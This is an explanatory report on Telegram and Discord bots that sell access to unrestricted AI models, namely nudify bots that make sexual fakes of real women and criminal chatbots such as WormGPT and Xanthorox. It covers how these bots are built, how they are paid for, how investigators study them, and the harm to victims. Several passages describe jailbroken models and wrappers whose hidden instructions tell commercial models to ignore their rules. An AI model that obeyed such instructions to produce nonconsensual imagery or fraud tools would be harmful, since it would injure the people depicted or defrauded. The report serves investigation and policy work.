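# Messaging platform bots that give the public access to unrestricted AI models

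## What these bots are and who stands behind them

A bot on a messaging platform is a program that people use through a chat window. It has a name and a profile, like a person's account, but software on a remote computer produces its replies. Telegram and Discord both allow outside developers to add bots to their apps, and most of these bots are harmless. Some, however, give the public access to unrestricted AI models, which comply with harmful requests because they never had safeguards or because someone removed or defeated them. Nudify bots, for example, turn photos of clothed people into fake nude or sexual images, and other bots offer help with fraud.

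These abilities existed before the bots, which mainly make them easier to reach. Someone with a phone can use a bot to undress a photo, without the skill and the computer with a graphics processor needed to run the software at home. Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* describes two weeks of research in June 2026 by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit investigative organisation. People who opened one of the bots usually saw a menu, a credit balance and a prompt to upload a picture.

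### One request, there and back

A bot's operator is the person or company that runs it and collects the money. To set up a Telegram bot that alters photos, for example, the operator first messages BotFather, Telegram's own bot for registering other bots. The operator chooses a username and receives a token, a string of characters that works like a password. According to Telegram's *Bots*, an introduction for developers, anyone who holds the token has full control of the bot. Registration is free, and the bot's account doesn't need its own phone number.

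The operator then runs the bot's code on a server and uses the token to connect it to Telegram's Bot API, an interface that lets the code exchange messages with Telegram. The server can be independent of Telegram. Telegram's *Marvin's Marvellous Guide to All Things Webhook* says it can be anywhere, as long as Telegram can reach it.

The user has to start the conversation, because a Telegram bot cannot. The user taps a button, picks an effect from the menu and sends a photo. Telegram relays the photo to the operator's server, where the code typically checks the user's credit and passes the photo to an AI model. The model may run on the same machine, or it may belong to another company that accepts requests through its own API. The code then sends the new picture to the chat through Telegram, and the user's credit goes down. A bot that writes text works the same way, with a typed request in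 place of the photo.

Telegram therefore carries the messages in both directions, but the picture is changed on machines that Telegram does not run. In its guide to bot features, Telegram says it provides messaging, presentation and access for AI bots, and leaves the model and the bot's logic "entirely up to you". In its terms for bot developers, Telegram adds that bots run on their developers' own servers and that it has no affiliation with them.

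Telegram can therefore delete a bot but cannot switch off the model behind it. The operator keeps the code and often the customers. Telegram still has some control over the exchange because it carries the messages. Under the same terms, it may at any time delete any message or file sent to or from a bot.

### The parties

Many bots probably rely on more than one operator and one model. Jarvis describes the Telegram bot as a storefront, with the controlling code, payment system and image generation all elsewhere. Some operators may own no model and instead forward the user's photo to an upstream provider (a larger service that generates images for several bots), keeping the difference between what the user pays and what the provider charges. Jarvis calls this a plausible commercial pattern but does not claim that every bot follows it. The evidence is partly WIRED's reporting that large deepfake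 websites sell API access to others, and partly that supposedly separate bots share menus, price tiers, error messages and watermarks. Two operators who copied the same public code would also have matching menus, so such similarities justify further investigation but don't prove that bots share a provider.

| Party | Part in the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sends the photo or text and asks for the result | Anyone with an account |
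| Operator | Registers the bot, runs its code, sets prices | Often known only by a username |
| Messaging platform | Carries messages in both directions | Telegram, Discord |
| Upstream provider | Generates results for several bots | A deepfake website that sells API access |
| Model host | Stores a model for download, or supplies the computers it runs on | Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites for sharing models; cloud companies |
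| Model developer | Trained and released the model | Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion |
| Payment service | Moves the user's money | Apple, Google, cryptocurrency services |

One company can appear in several of these rows. The person in the photo isn't listed because she has no contract with anyone in the chain, and she may never learn that it exists.

Even this list is incomplete. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind AI-made intimate images of non-consenting people into 11 categories. These include search engines, app stores and advertising platforms, which help users find the tools.

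### Where the model comes from

An operator can reach a model in several ways, and they differ mostly in how much control the model's developer keeps.

Every request to a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, goes through a website or API that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. An operator who wants forbidden output from such a model has to find a gap in its safeguards or jailbreak it, which means inducing it to ignore them. Ding and colleagues cite a Telegram channel, reported in January 2026, where thousands of users worked on jailbreaking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A jailbreak can stop working whenever the developer closes the gap.

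An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. Users can then run the model privately and change it, and the developer cannot see their requests or recall the copies. One common change is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples to make it good at a particular task. Ding and colleagues report that Hugging Face and Civitai have hosted almost 35,000 fine-tuned "deepfake" variants of open-weight image models, most of them sexual. In 2025 Civitai banned models that depict real people. Users soon reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

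A "hosted" model, whether open-weight or closed, runs on somebody else's computers and answers over the internet. Closed models are nearly always hosted by their developers, but an upstream provider can also host a fine-tuned variant of an open-weight model and sell access to it. The operator who buys that access may not know what the model is, and outsiders generally do not. Ding and colleagues note that nudify services advertise their use of generative AI without naming the model, and they know of no study that has traced the connection between these services and specific models.

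### How the operator gets paid

In June 2024 Telegram introduced Stars, its own currency for digital purchases, so that bots could sell digital goods within the rules of the Apple and Google app stores (Telegram, 2024). It did so under pressure from Apple. A bot developer posted Telegram's notice on Apple's developer forum under the title *Clarification on App Store Policy Regarding Payments Through Telegram Bots/MiniApps*. In the notice, Telegram explains that Apple had objected to a bot that took customers' money directly instead of through in-app purchase.

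A user buys Stars through Apple or Google, or from a Telegram bot called PremiumBot, and spends them in the chat. The Stars go to the bot's balance, which the operator can later exchange at a rate Telegram sets, currently $0.013 per Star. A picture priced at 100 Stars earns the operator $1.30. Telegram recommends that AI chatbots use a feature that sorts private chats into topics. If the operator has turned it on, Telegram first withholds 15%, leaving about $1.10. An outside company, Fragment, handles the payout. Jarvis points out that the buyer does not have to enter a name or card details on the invoice.

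Telegram requires payment in Stars for all digital goods, though some of the bots that CIR examined also advertised cryptocurrency or outside payment pages. Telegram tells users that it "does not process payments", which is accurate for the card charge, since Apple, Google or another processor makes it. But Telegram issues the Stars, sets their value to the operator, owns those in a bot's balance and can withhold them if the operator breaks the rules. It also gives the operator half the revenue from ads in the bot's chat. Nobody has shown how much of this Stars and advertising revenue comes from abusive bots.

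### Discord, and the ordinary uses of AI bots

Discord bots work on the same principle. The operator registers an application, receives a token and runs the code elsewhere, and Discord tells users that developers, not Discord, create and operate these apps. Discord is built around "servers", which here means shared spaces with members and channels, not computers. Discord's *Overview of Apps* describes two ways to install a bot. The owner of a server, or a member with permission to manage it, can add the bot there, and by default every member can then use it. A user can also add the bot to a personal account and use it in private chats, group chats and any server. Telegram bots can join groups too, but on Discord a server is the usual starting point. This gives some control to one more person, the administrator who added the bot and can remove it.

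The best-known AI bot on Discord was a respectable product, an image generator from a small research lab called Midjourney. People typed "/imagine" and a description, and the bot returned a picture. According to Discord's promotional account of the partnership, Midjourney opened its server to the public in July 2022 and reached the platform's limit of one million members within three months. The Decoder reported that year that the lab had about ten employees. Midjourney had developed the model and ran the bot itself, so it was clear whose product it was.

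Midjourney deliberately showed requests and results in public channels, where newcomers could learn from other people's prompts. Some nudify services also have public galleries, which show strangers fake nudes of real women.

*A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots* (Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found AI bots that do everyday tasks such as translating, reading text out of photos, editing pictures and searching the web. Others chat with people who are learning a language or want encouragement with their fitness. Only about 5% of the 32,000 bots in the sample fell into the "underground" category, which covers stolen data, pirated accounts and fake nudes. A rule against all AI bots would mostly affect translators and study aids.

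### From one undressing bot to a market

The first widely reported case predates the current generation of AI. In June 2019 an anonymous team released DeepNude, a desktop program that "undressed" photos of women. The team withdrew it within five days, but copies survived. On 11 July a Telegram bot appeared that probably ran an open-source version of the program on outside servers, so users needed no graphics processor. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) investigated the bot for Sensity, a deepfake detection company, in *Automating Image Abuse*. The bot was free, but 100 roubles (about $1.50) bought 12 coins, which removed the watermark and let the user skip the queue. In a poll on the bot's own channel, 70% of respondents said they were targeting private individuals, and 16% said celebrities.

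By the end of July 2020, two channels attached to the bot had published 104,852 of its images. Sensity's summary reports this as 104,852 women, but the actual number could be lower, because one woman can appear in several images, or higher, because most images may never have reached a public channel. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* reported, citing researchers, that users had uploaded photos of more than 680,000 women to the bot. Sensity gave its data to Telegram and to law enforcement. Telegram had not replied when Sensity published, but Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation into the platform.

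In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which could draw almost anything from a written description. This gave operators a far more capable model to adapt than DeepNude, which could do only one thing. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that "they released the whole thing". Anybody with a good enough graphics card could run it at home. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), it lacked the filters that OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2, used to block images of public figures.

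Text bots followed in 2023. *Hype vs. Reality*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that sellers on underground forums began to offer chatbots for criminals from about June, and that WormGPT was among the first. The Hacker News' *New AI Tool 'FraudGPT' Emerges, Tailored for Sophisticated Attacks* (2023) reported that the seller of another, FraudGPT, was advertising it in Telegram channels by late July. Trend Micro suspected that some of these products were only a jailbroken ChatGPT under a new name, which would mean the sellers were cheating their customers.

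Telegram's *Terms of Service for Bots* makes operators "solely responsible" for what their bots provide and has users agree to bring any claim against the operator, not Telegram. The woman in the photo did not agree to these terms. If she looks for the operator, she may find only a username and a server abroad. If she looks for the model's developer, she may find someone who published it years ago and has never heard of the bot. Telegram did not make the picture, but it delivered it and can remove the bot. This leaves the question of how much responsibility the operator, the developer and Telegram should each bear for the harm.

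## Examining a bot that makes sexual images of real people

An investigator has to establish what a nudify bot offers before anyone can divide responsibility for it. The investigator can do most of this from the bot's screens, without making an image.

### Looking without uploading or paying

Researchers who study these services often use the walkthrough method. The investigator goes through the product screen by screen as a new user would, from the welcome page to the prices to closing the account, taking notes and screenshots. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) used the method on nudify websites, and *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) used it on websites and Telegram bots.

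Neither team uploaded a photo. Gibson and colleagues thought it unethical to give potentially hostile operators pictures of real people, including stock photos and pictures of celebrities or themselves. ISD ruled out non-human pictures as well, because these could still help train the operator's model. It also declined to pay, because the money would have gone to the people under investigation. The law also restricts investigators in the UK, where requesting an AI-generated sexual image of a real adult without their consent has been an offence since 6 February 2026.

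Some journalists have gone further and tested a bot. The Korea Daily's *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn in South Korea* describes an August 2024 test of a Telegram bot using a face generated by ChatGPT. Within 30 seconds, the bot returned an image of the face on a nude body. The test showed that the bot worked, which could not be established from a menu alone, and it avoided using a real woman's picture. But it also gave the operator another picture, and such a test adds little for an investigator who only needs to document what the bot offers.

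Jarvis advises investigators to collect public menus, referral posts, payment prompts, policy claims and redirects to backup sites, though each kind of evidence has limits.

| Item to record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Menu and sample pictures | The operator offers to undress people, and whom the product is built for | Whether the bot delivers what it advertises |
| Prices and credit bundles | The service is commercial, and what an image costs | How many people buy |
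| Payment prompt | Which payment routes the operator advertises; a wallet address may link several bots | Whether the route works, and whether the payment company knows |
| Referral terms | The operator rewards users for recruiting others | How many people they recruit |
| Public gallery | The service spreads images as well as making them | Who the people are |
| Privacy claims | What the operator promises its users | Where photos go, and whether anyone deletes them |
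| Linked sites | Where the bot sends its users | Whether the same person runs both |

A payment company's name or logo on a site does not prove that the site can take payments through that company. ISD found the names of Stripe, Square and PayPal on dozens of the 181 nudify websites it surveyed, but did not check whether the sites could take such payments. When it examined 28 of the sites by hand, it found card options that went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. An investigator should therefore follow the payment prompt as far as the invoice and record what appears there. Jarvis notes that this rarely requires completing the purchase.

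Galleries need the most care because they may contain sexual images of children. ISD did not keep the abusive images it found. Researchers can avoid making another copy by writing a dated note of the gallery's address and functions. Gibson and colleagues used accounts that nobody could trace to them and hired a therapist for the team. They did not name the websites, to avoid sending them visitors.

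### What CIR found in the bots

Over two weeks in June 2026, CIR's investigators examined the bots' public screens and metadata, their channels, galleries and payment prompts, and the web pages they linked to. They also reviewed older posts, where many of the links were dead. Jarvis presents the result as a map of recurring behaviour and does not say how many bots the investigators reviewed. The study can therefore show that a feature exists and recurs, but not what share of bots have it.

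Several bots gave new users enough free credit to try an effect. Milder effects sometimes stayed free, while the menu promoted more explicit ones at a higher price. Daily bonuses and lotteries gave users a reason to return. Many bots also issued a personal referral link, which earned its owner credits, points or premium access when someone joined through it. Jarvis calls this design habit-forming. It resembles a mobile game's, but CIR did not track users, so it could not measure how many came back.

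Several bots and linked services also displayed users' results in public or semi-public galleries, feeds and rankings. Some rewarded popular posts, which gave users a reason to publish pictures they might otherwise have kept private. Some of the source photos looked like Instagram screenshots. The people pictured needed only to have shared an ordinary photo, not an intimate one.

CIR found no meaningful check that the person in the photo had agreed, and neither did ISD, which identified at least 36 nudify bots on Telegram in March 2026. Most of the bots ISD analysed had no terms of use. Some required users to be adults and banned fakes of minors, and a few asked for the consent of the person shown, but none appeared to enforce these rules. An investigator who never uploads a photo cannot rule out a filter that acts only after the upload. Such a filter might recognise a celebrity or a child,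 but it would be unlikely to establish that a stranger had consented.

The products were also made for pictures of women. Every product that CIR reviewed advertised only female bodies. Some options accepted photos of men, but the results often still made a woman the sexual subject.

Operators' privacy promises are the weakest evidence. Some bots promised to keep uploads private or delete them, and others said little about storage. Users cannot check what happens to a photo after they upload it, and the bot may send it to an upstream provider.

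Determining whether referral rewards bring in users requires data from outside the bots. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities between June and November 2025. Of the 1,543 users who mentioned a commercial nudify app, 66% also shared a referral link. About 380 replies to one post about a Telegram undressing bot contained referral links, some probably posted by automated accounts. The word "consent" appeared in one of the 3,683 submissions that mentioned an app.

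A change at one app suggests that the credits drive much of this promotion. In October 2025 the app's owner changed the terms to allow it to end rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. The app had been the most discussed in the sample, but mentions of it then dropped sharply, and most of the later ones came from users complaining about lost credits. This is a single case without a control group.

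### How the bots compare with websites

Many of these features are older than the bots CIR saw. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 nudify websites in July 2024. They had compiled 24 from non-governmental organisations' lists and articles ranking the "top" nudify apps, but four had gone offline. Two researchers coded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), then one of them coded the rest. The sample covers sites that were easy to find from the United States, so it is not a census.

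Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Eighteen had an automatic undressing tool, and nine could place the person in a sexual act. Ten had terms of service that mentioned the consent of the person depicted, but only seven mentioned it where an ordinary user would see it. Seven required the person depicted to be an adult, but stated this only in their terms. Six never asked whether the user was an adult.

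Fourteen sites offered something free. Eight of these would undress the person in a photo at no charge, but blurred or watermarked the result until the user paid. At the cheapest paid level, the average price per image was $0.31, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00, excluding one site where a human editor did the work for $20 a picture. Five sites gave users two or three credits for each person they referred. Eight sites ran affiliate programmes, which pay promoters a share of the revenue from customers they bring in, and the six that published a rate paid between 25% and 50%. Affiliates of Telegram bots claim similar rates. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes and automated archives*, which reports research by the organisation AI Forensics, mentions a commission of 40%.

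The bots are not obviously cheaper. ISD found that prices in Telegram bots generally started at around $1 for an image or video. The two figures come from different years and measure different things, so they don't show that bots cost more, but they also don't support the idea that people choose bots for the price.

Bots and websites differ most in how they take payment. Seventeen of the 20 websites accepted cryptocurrency, according to the paper's results (its discussion gives 16), and five of those accepted nothing else. Four offered a 10–20% discount for paying with cryptocurrency. Only eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted cards. Many Telegram bots take only Stars or other in-app payments, according to ISD, but at least four of the 28 websites it examined closely also accepted Stars.

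Free samples, credits, referral bonuses, tiered prices and a focus on women are features of the whole trade. Galleries also appear on websites. A messaging app mostly adds convenience. The user already has an account and a way to pay, and can find the bot through the app's own search. The finished picture arrives in a chat, where the user can forward it to a group of classmates in a few taps. Telegram controls the search, the Stars and the delivery, but not how an operator designs a price list. CIR also saw daily bonuses and lotteries in bots, which Gibson and colleagues do not report for websites, but these don't require a messaging app.

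### What a credit buys

Credits make it hard to see what an image costs. The bot that The Korea Daily tested gave away the first pictures and then charged 49 cents per photo, with prices starting at $4.90. An online post by Lovstuhagen, which appears to copy a Korean news report, describes what looks like the same price list in more detail. The first two images were free, and each one after that cost one "diamond", worth $0.49. Users had to buy at least ten diamonds. They could also earn free ones by inviting friends, but Lovstuhagen does not give the number.

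For the example below, suppose that each friend was worth two diamonds, the lower of the rates that Gibson and colleagues found on websites.

| What the user does | Images | Total paid | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the free images | 2 | $0 | $0 |
| Wants one more and buys the minimum | 3 | $4.90 | $1.63 |
| Uses the whole purchase | 12 | $4.90 | $0.41 |
| Also invites five friends | 22 | $4.90 | $0.22 |
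| Invites five friends and never pays | 12 | $0 | $0 |

Users pay the full minimum purchase price for the third image and nothing more for the next nine, so someone who wanted one picture has a reason to make ten. Referrals halve the average cost, or remove it for users who recruit others instead of paying.

The operator can afford this. It gives away four images per recruit, two to the person who sent the invitation and two to the newcomer. The cheapest website in Gibson and colleagues' sample sold images for $0.06. If an image costs the operator no more than that, each recruit costs at most $0.24. A recruit who buys the minimum pays $4.90 for ten images that cost at most $0.60 to make. One buyer among 17 recruits would cover the cost of generating images for all of them, before payment fees and other expenses. Some services take even less risk. One Reddit post quoted by Medeiros and colleagues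 offered two credits only after the invited friend had bought some.

### The people in the pictures

Outsiders rarely know whose photos people upload to a bot. The best recent evidence comes from 4chan, an anonymous forum where people post photos of others and ask for sexual fakes of them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 41 days of posts on one 4chan board, from late January to early March 2026, and identifies 24,105 sexual fakes. People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.78% of these fakes and were the subject of 74.75% of the 16,876 requests.

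These are percentages of pictures and requests, not of distinct people. Software identified which pictures showed celebrities, and it was right for 88 of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. If all its mistakes were celebrities classed as non-celebrities, the true share of non-celebrity pictures could be below half. The share of requests would still be above half after an error of that size, so it is the more reliable figure. The researchers also counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so some of the people in that group are unknown to most of the public.

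Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier work and conclude that abuse has shifted towards ordinary people. The contrast probably overstates the change, because much of the earlier research looked at MrDeepFakes, a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets. Requests on 4chan may also not reflect how people use bots, since 4chan users often prefer to run models themselves and someone with a working bot has no need to post a request. Still, most respondents to the 2020 poll of bot users said they were targeting private individuals, which is consistent with Cui and colleagues' conclusion.

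ISD found 4chan users asking for fakes of sisters, cousins and former partners. One wanted to use pictures of a teacher to endanger her job, and another planned to leak a fake into a woman's group chat while she was "at the peak of her instability".

South Korea saw the results on a large scale in 2024. *South Korea's deepfake porn crisis* (The Week) reports that police recorded 297 sexual deepfake cases in the first seven months of the year. A single case can involve dozens of people. *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that a group of men led by a Seoul National University graduate allegedly made and shared fakes of 61 identified victims on Telegram. Jarvis cites reports that the wider abuse affected more than 500 schools and universities. Many of the victims and suspects were minors, and most of those arrested were teenagers.

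ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* includes an account that a 30-year-old victim gave to the Associated Press. In 2021 she received fake nudes of herself on Telegram, made from photos she had posted on the messaging app KakaoTalk. Doctors diagnosed her with panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder the following year, and her doctoral studies stopped for a year. Police detained five men over fakes of about 20 women, including her. Two of the men had attended her university, but she had no meaningful memory of either.

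Her case shows the harm that sexual fakes do, but it doesn't establish that a bot made the pictures. They combined her face with nude photos of strangers, which ordinary editing software can do. The closest link to bots in the Korean reports is a Telegram channel with more than 220,000 members. According to The Korea Times, the channel had a built-in program that turned a photo into a nude, and its operators encouraged members to share photos of women they knew.

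The harm also affects women who have never found a fake of themselves. As the news spread, Korean women began deleting their pictures from social media. That offers limited protection, because a bot can use a friend's photo or a school picture instead. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, sexual fakes of more than 20 schoolgirls circulated on WhatsApp. Jarvis reports that several of the girls needed psychological support and some faced blackmail. A court later convicted 15 minors.

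Victims who look for help often meet disbelief. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes people who were told they should not have posted their photos, or were accused by police of overreacting. Others cannot find out who did it. CNN (2025) reported that police told a Korean woman whose face had been put on nude pictures that the only way to identify the poster was to ask Twitter for the user's details.

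A watermark can sometimes show which service made an image, even when the user remains unknown. Gibson and colleagues suggest that regulators who receive reports of abusive images could use these marks to identify which services produce the most. However, seven of the 20 websites in their study included watermark removal in their most expensive subscription.

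## Examining a bot sold for fraud and cybercrime

Bots sold for fraud are harder to judge than nudify bots, whose users can tell within a minute or so whether they work. Sellers of fraud bots advertise large language models (AI systems that write text and code) that will produce malicious software, fake websites and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Some sellers claim to have built the model themselves, which buyers can't easily check because they see only a chat window.

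The seller may be running an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Or the product may be a wrapper, which is a new name and some hidden instructions added to someone else's chatbot, often a commercial one. Sometimes there is no product, and the seller just keeps the buyer's money. Anyone who wants to stop the bot needs to know which it is, because a developer can cut off a wrapper's access to its commercial chatbot but can't cut off an open-weight model that has already been downloaded.

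Many of these services run on a website, and their sellers use Telegram or Discord only to advertise, bargain and help customers, so deleting the channel does not shut down the service.

### Checking that a product exists

FraudGPT, one of the first criminal chatbots to attract press attention, seems to have been a scam. Researchers at Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, contacted its seller on Telegram. After long negotiations they received a username and password, which didn't work. The seller then asked them to pay cryptocurrency for a "crack" that would get them past the login page. The researchers concluded that the seller had no working product, and several other buyers described the same experience to them.

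In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe similar purchases of FraudGPT, WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT. They paid in cryptocurrency and never received access to any of the three. The bots may still have existed, because a seller may withhold access from a customer who seems to be a researcher. The seller of another bot, DarkBERT, grew wary when the team asked how well it performed, and refused to sell. But people on underground forums had also complained of paying for WormGPT or FraudGPT and getting nothing.

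An investigator can start with forum complaints and a request for a free trial. Lin and colleagues always asked for a trial copy first, and got two of their nine samples that way. They bought the other seven with approval from their university's ethics board. Buying access still gives money to a criminal, but the case for it is stronger than with a nudify bot, because an investigator learns much less from a text bot's menu.

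Buyers still fall for such offers. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) report that forum scams increased in 2026, often involving fake access to Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model.

### The first systematic measurement

Lin and colleagues coined "Malla" for malicious applications built on large language models. They searched 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 services for sale. They also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model.

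The study's headline figure of 212 covers both groups, so it is a poor guide to the size of the commercial market. The researchers counted a free chatbot only if it had given a usable answer to at least one malicious request, and 198 met that criterion.

The team identified eight models behind these products. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003) and two from Anthropic (Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k). The other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were fine-tuned variants of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Commercial models powered 196 of the 198 free chatbots, including 174 that used GPT-3.5. Of the seven paid services whose model the team identified, six used OpenAI models.

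The researchers identified the models behind the bots from what the sellers had left visible. Poe and FlowGPT displayed the model's name on the chatbot's page. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, which showed which OpenAI model it called. For bots on websites, the team inspected the data passing between the browser and the server. EscapeGPT's requests, for example, contained the name GPT-3.5.

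The models behind three services remained uncertain, so the team compared the services' answers with those of known models. It sent 20 malicious requests to each of six candidate models, six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and collected 15,114 answers. It converted the answers into numbers and trained a neural network to tell the models apart. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on answers held back from its training, precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that about 87% of the network's attributions were correct and it recognised about 87% of each model's answers. The network matched DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored.

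This classifier could only choose among the six models in its training data, so it would have misidentified any other model a seller used. The results are credible because they agreed with the sellers' own statements and with the website traffic. An investigator repeating the exercise today would need a far longer list of candidate models.

### What the bots could produce

The team sent each of 31 malicious requests three times to each of its nine samples. The samples performed unevenly, as the results for six of them show.

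| Service | Price | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Readable emails that also passed a spam filter | Phishing sites that worked in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% | 27% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
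| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

Price was no guide to quality. Evil-GPT cost $10 and beat BadGPT, at $120 a month, on all four measures.

Because code that compiles may still do nothing useful, two security professionals reviewed 30 pieces of code and 30 phishing sites that had passed the technical checks and evaded antivirus tools. They judged 26 pieces of code and 27 sites to be malicious. The bots did much worse when asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of open-source software. Of the 50 programs they produced, 22 compiled and none worked. Several only printed a description of the flaw.

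The bots' phishing emails were also less convincing than those written before GPT-3.5 existed. The team showed a mixture of real and fake messages to 83 adults in the United States, who recognised 78% of the bots' phishing emails and 69% of the older ones. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Most of the bots' emails urgently demanded account details or money, which made readers suspicious, while the older emails more often invited a reply or pointed to an attachment. The researchers had removed sender addresses and links, so people might do better or worse with a real inbox.

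All eight models have long been superseded, so the failed break-ins and clumsy emails don't show what a wrapper over a current model can do. The study's findings about how the trade works are less dated. OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 in January 2024, which disabled WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. By March 2024, only four of the nine services in the sample were still available. Reporting the 198 free chatbots to their hosts had less effect, and 150 stayed online.

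Lin and colleagues also traced WormGPT's income. They found a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address that its seller used, and looked up the payments on the public record of transactions. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments, and the team checked that the amounts fitted WormGPT's prices. Unless the seller had other addresses, WormGPT had few customers for a product with such a reputation, and some of them, like the researchers, may have received nothing.

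### WormGPT and its successors

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the original WormGPT was apparently built on GPT-J, a small open-weight model. WormGPT's creator claimed to have trained it further on malware, which would make it an altered open-weight model, though the alteration may have been slight. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a forum post by the self-described developers of a criminal chatbot based on GPT-J, who wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues conceal the chatbot's name, but the description fits WormGPT.

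WormGPT's creator closed it in 2023, blaming bad publicity, and other sellers took over the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later versions that the security company Cato Networks examined. One was a wrapper over xAI's Grok, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Both gave the model hidden instructions to ignore its rules. A Cato researcher said that xAI could in theory recognise such instructions and cut off the seller's access to Grok. Mistral cannot cut off access to an open-weight model in this way.

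Security companies produced most of the findings about the newer products. Because these companies also sell protection against the products, their descriptions of the danger call for more caution than their records of prices and channels.

| Product | First seen | Price | Where sellers reach customers | Model underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox | October 2024 | $300 a month; $2,500 a year for the advanced package | Website, Telegram, Discord, email | Google's Gemini, at least in part |
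| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free | GitHub (a site for sharing code), Telegram | Unknown; its creator claims a custom model |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Website, Telegram, underground forums | Unknown; its developers will not say |

Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. On request, WormGPT 4 produced a ransom note and a basic program that locks a victim's files. KawaiiGPT wrote a phishing email from a fake bank and simple programs for stealing emails and moving through a network. Unit 42 calls the code functional but "rudimentary". WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers and KawaiiGPT's had 180 members, though KawaiiGPT's creator claimed more than 500 registered users.

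Neither model's identity is certain. In an update, KawaiiGPT's creator mentions work involving Grok and Claude, which suggests the product doesn't rely entirely on its own model. Lifetime access to WormGPT 4 costs only $45 more than a year's access. A seller who had to pay a commercial developer for every request would lose money on long-term customers at that price, so either the model is cheap to run or the seller doesn't expect to stay in business long.

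Xanthorox is the best documented of the three. Its developer claims to have built the models and to run them on private servers, with no help from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Xanthorox wrote clear and effective malicious code, but it could not search the internet, had no access to criminal forums and did not know about fairly recent security flaws. Its hidden instructions mostly told the model to disregard moral limits and to play a flirtatious woman.

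The testers wondered why someone with a private model would need to bypass its rules. When they asked about the underlying model, the answers repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's computers. They sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in breach of the company's policies.

Google's confirmation is much stronger evidence than the rest. A chatbot can be wrong about its own identity, and hidden instructions don't prove that a model is commercial, since the Mixtral version of WormGPT also had them. An investigator who suspects a wrapper should therefore send the evidence to the likely developer, which can check its records and close the account.

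### Faces, voices and identity documents

Haotian AI, a Chinese-language product, changes a person's face during a live video call. It has made millions of dollars through sales on Telegram, according to Burgess, Newman and Yang in *The ultra-realistic AI face swapping platform driving romance scams*. It is advertised as offering up to 50 adjustments, including cheekbone size and eye position. Its marketing has targeted "pig butchering" scammers, who build a relationship with a victim online and then steal their money through a fake investment.

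Unlike many sellers of criminal chatbots, Haotian delivers face-swapping software that works. A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* obtained a copy and watched another man take on the reporter's face during a Microsoft Teams call, using only a gaming laptop and the software. The fake face stayed intact when the man pinched his cheek and covered his nose.

The anti-scam group ChongLuaDao thinks Haotian is probably a reworking of open-source face-swapping tools, and that its real value is its technical support, which lets people with no expertise use it. If so, its buyers, like the customers of nudify bots, are paying mainly for convenience.

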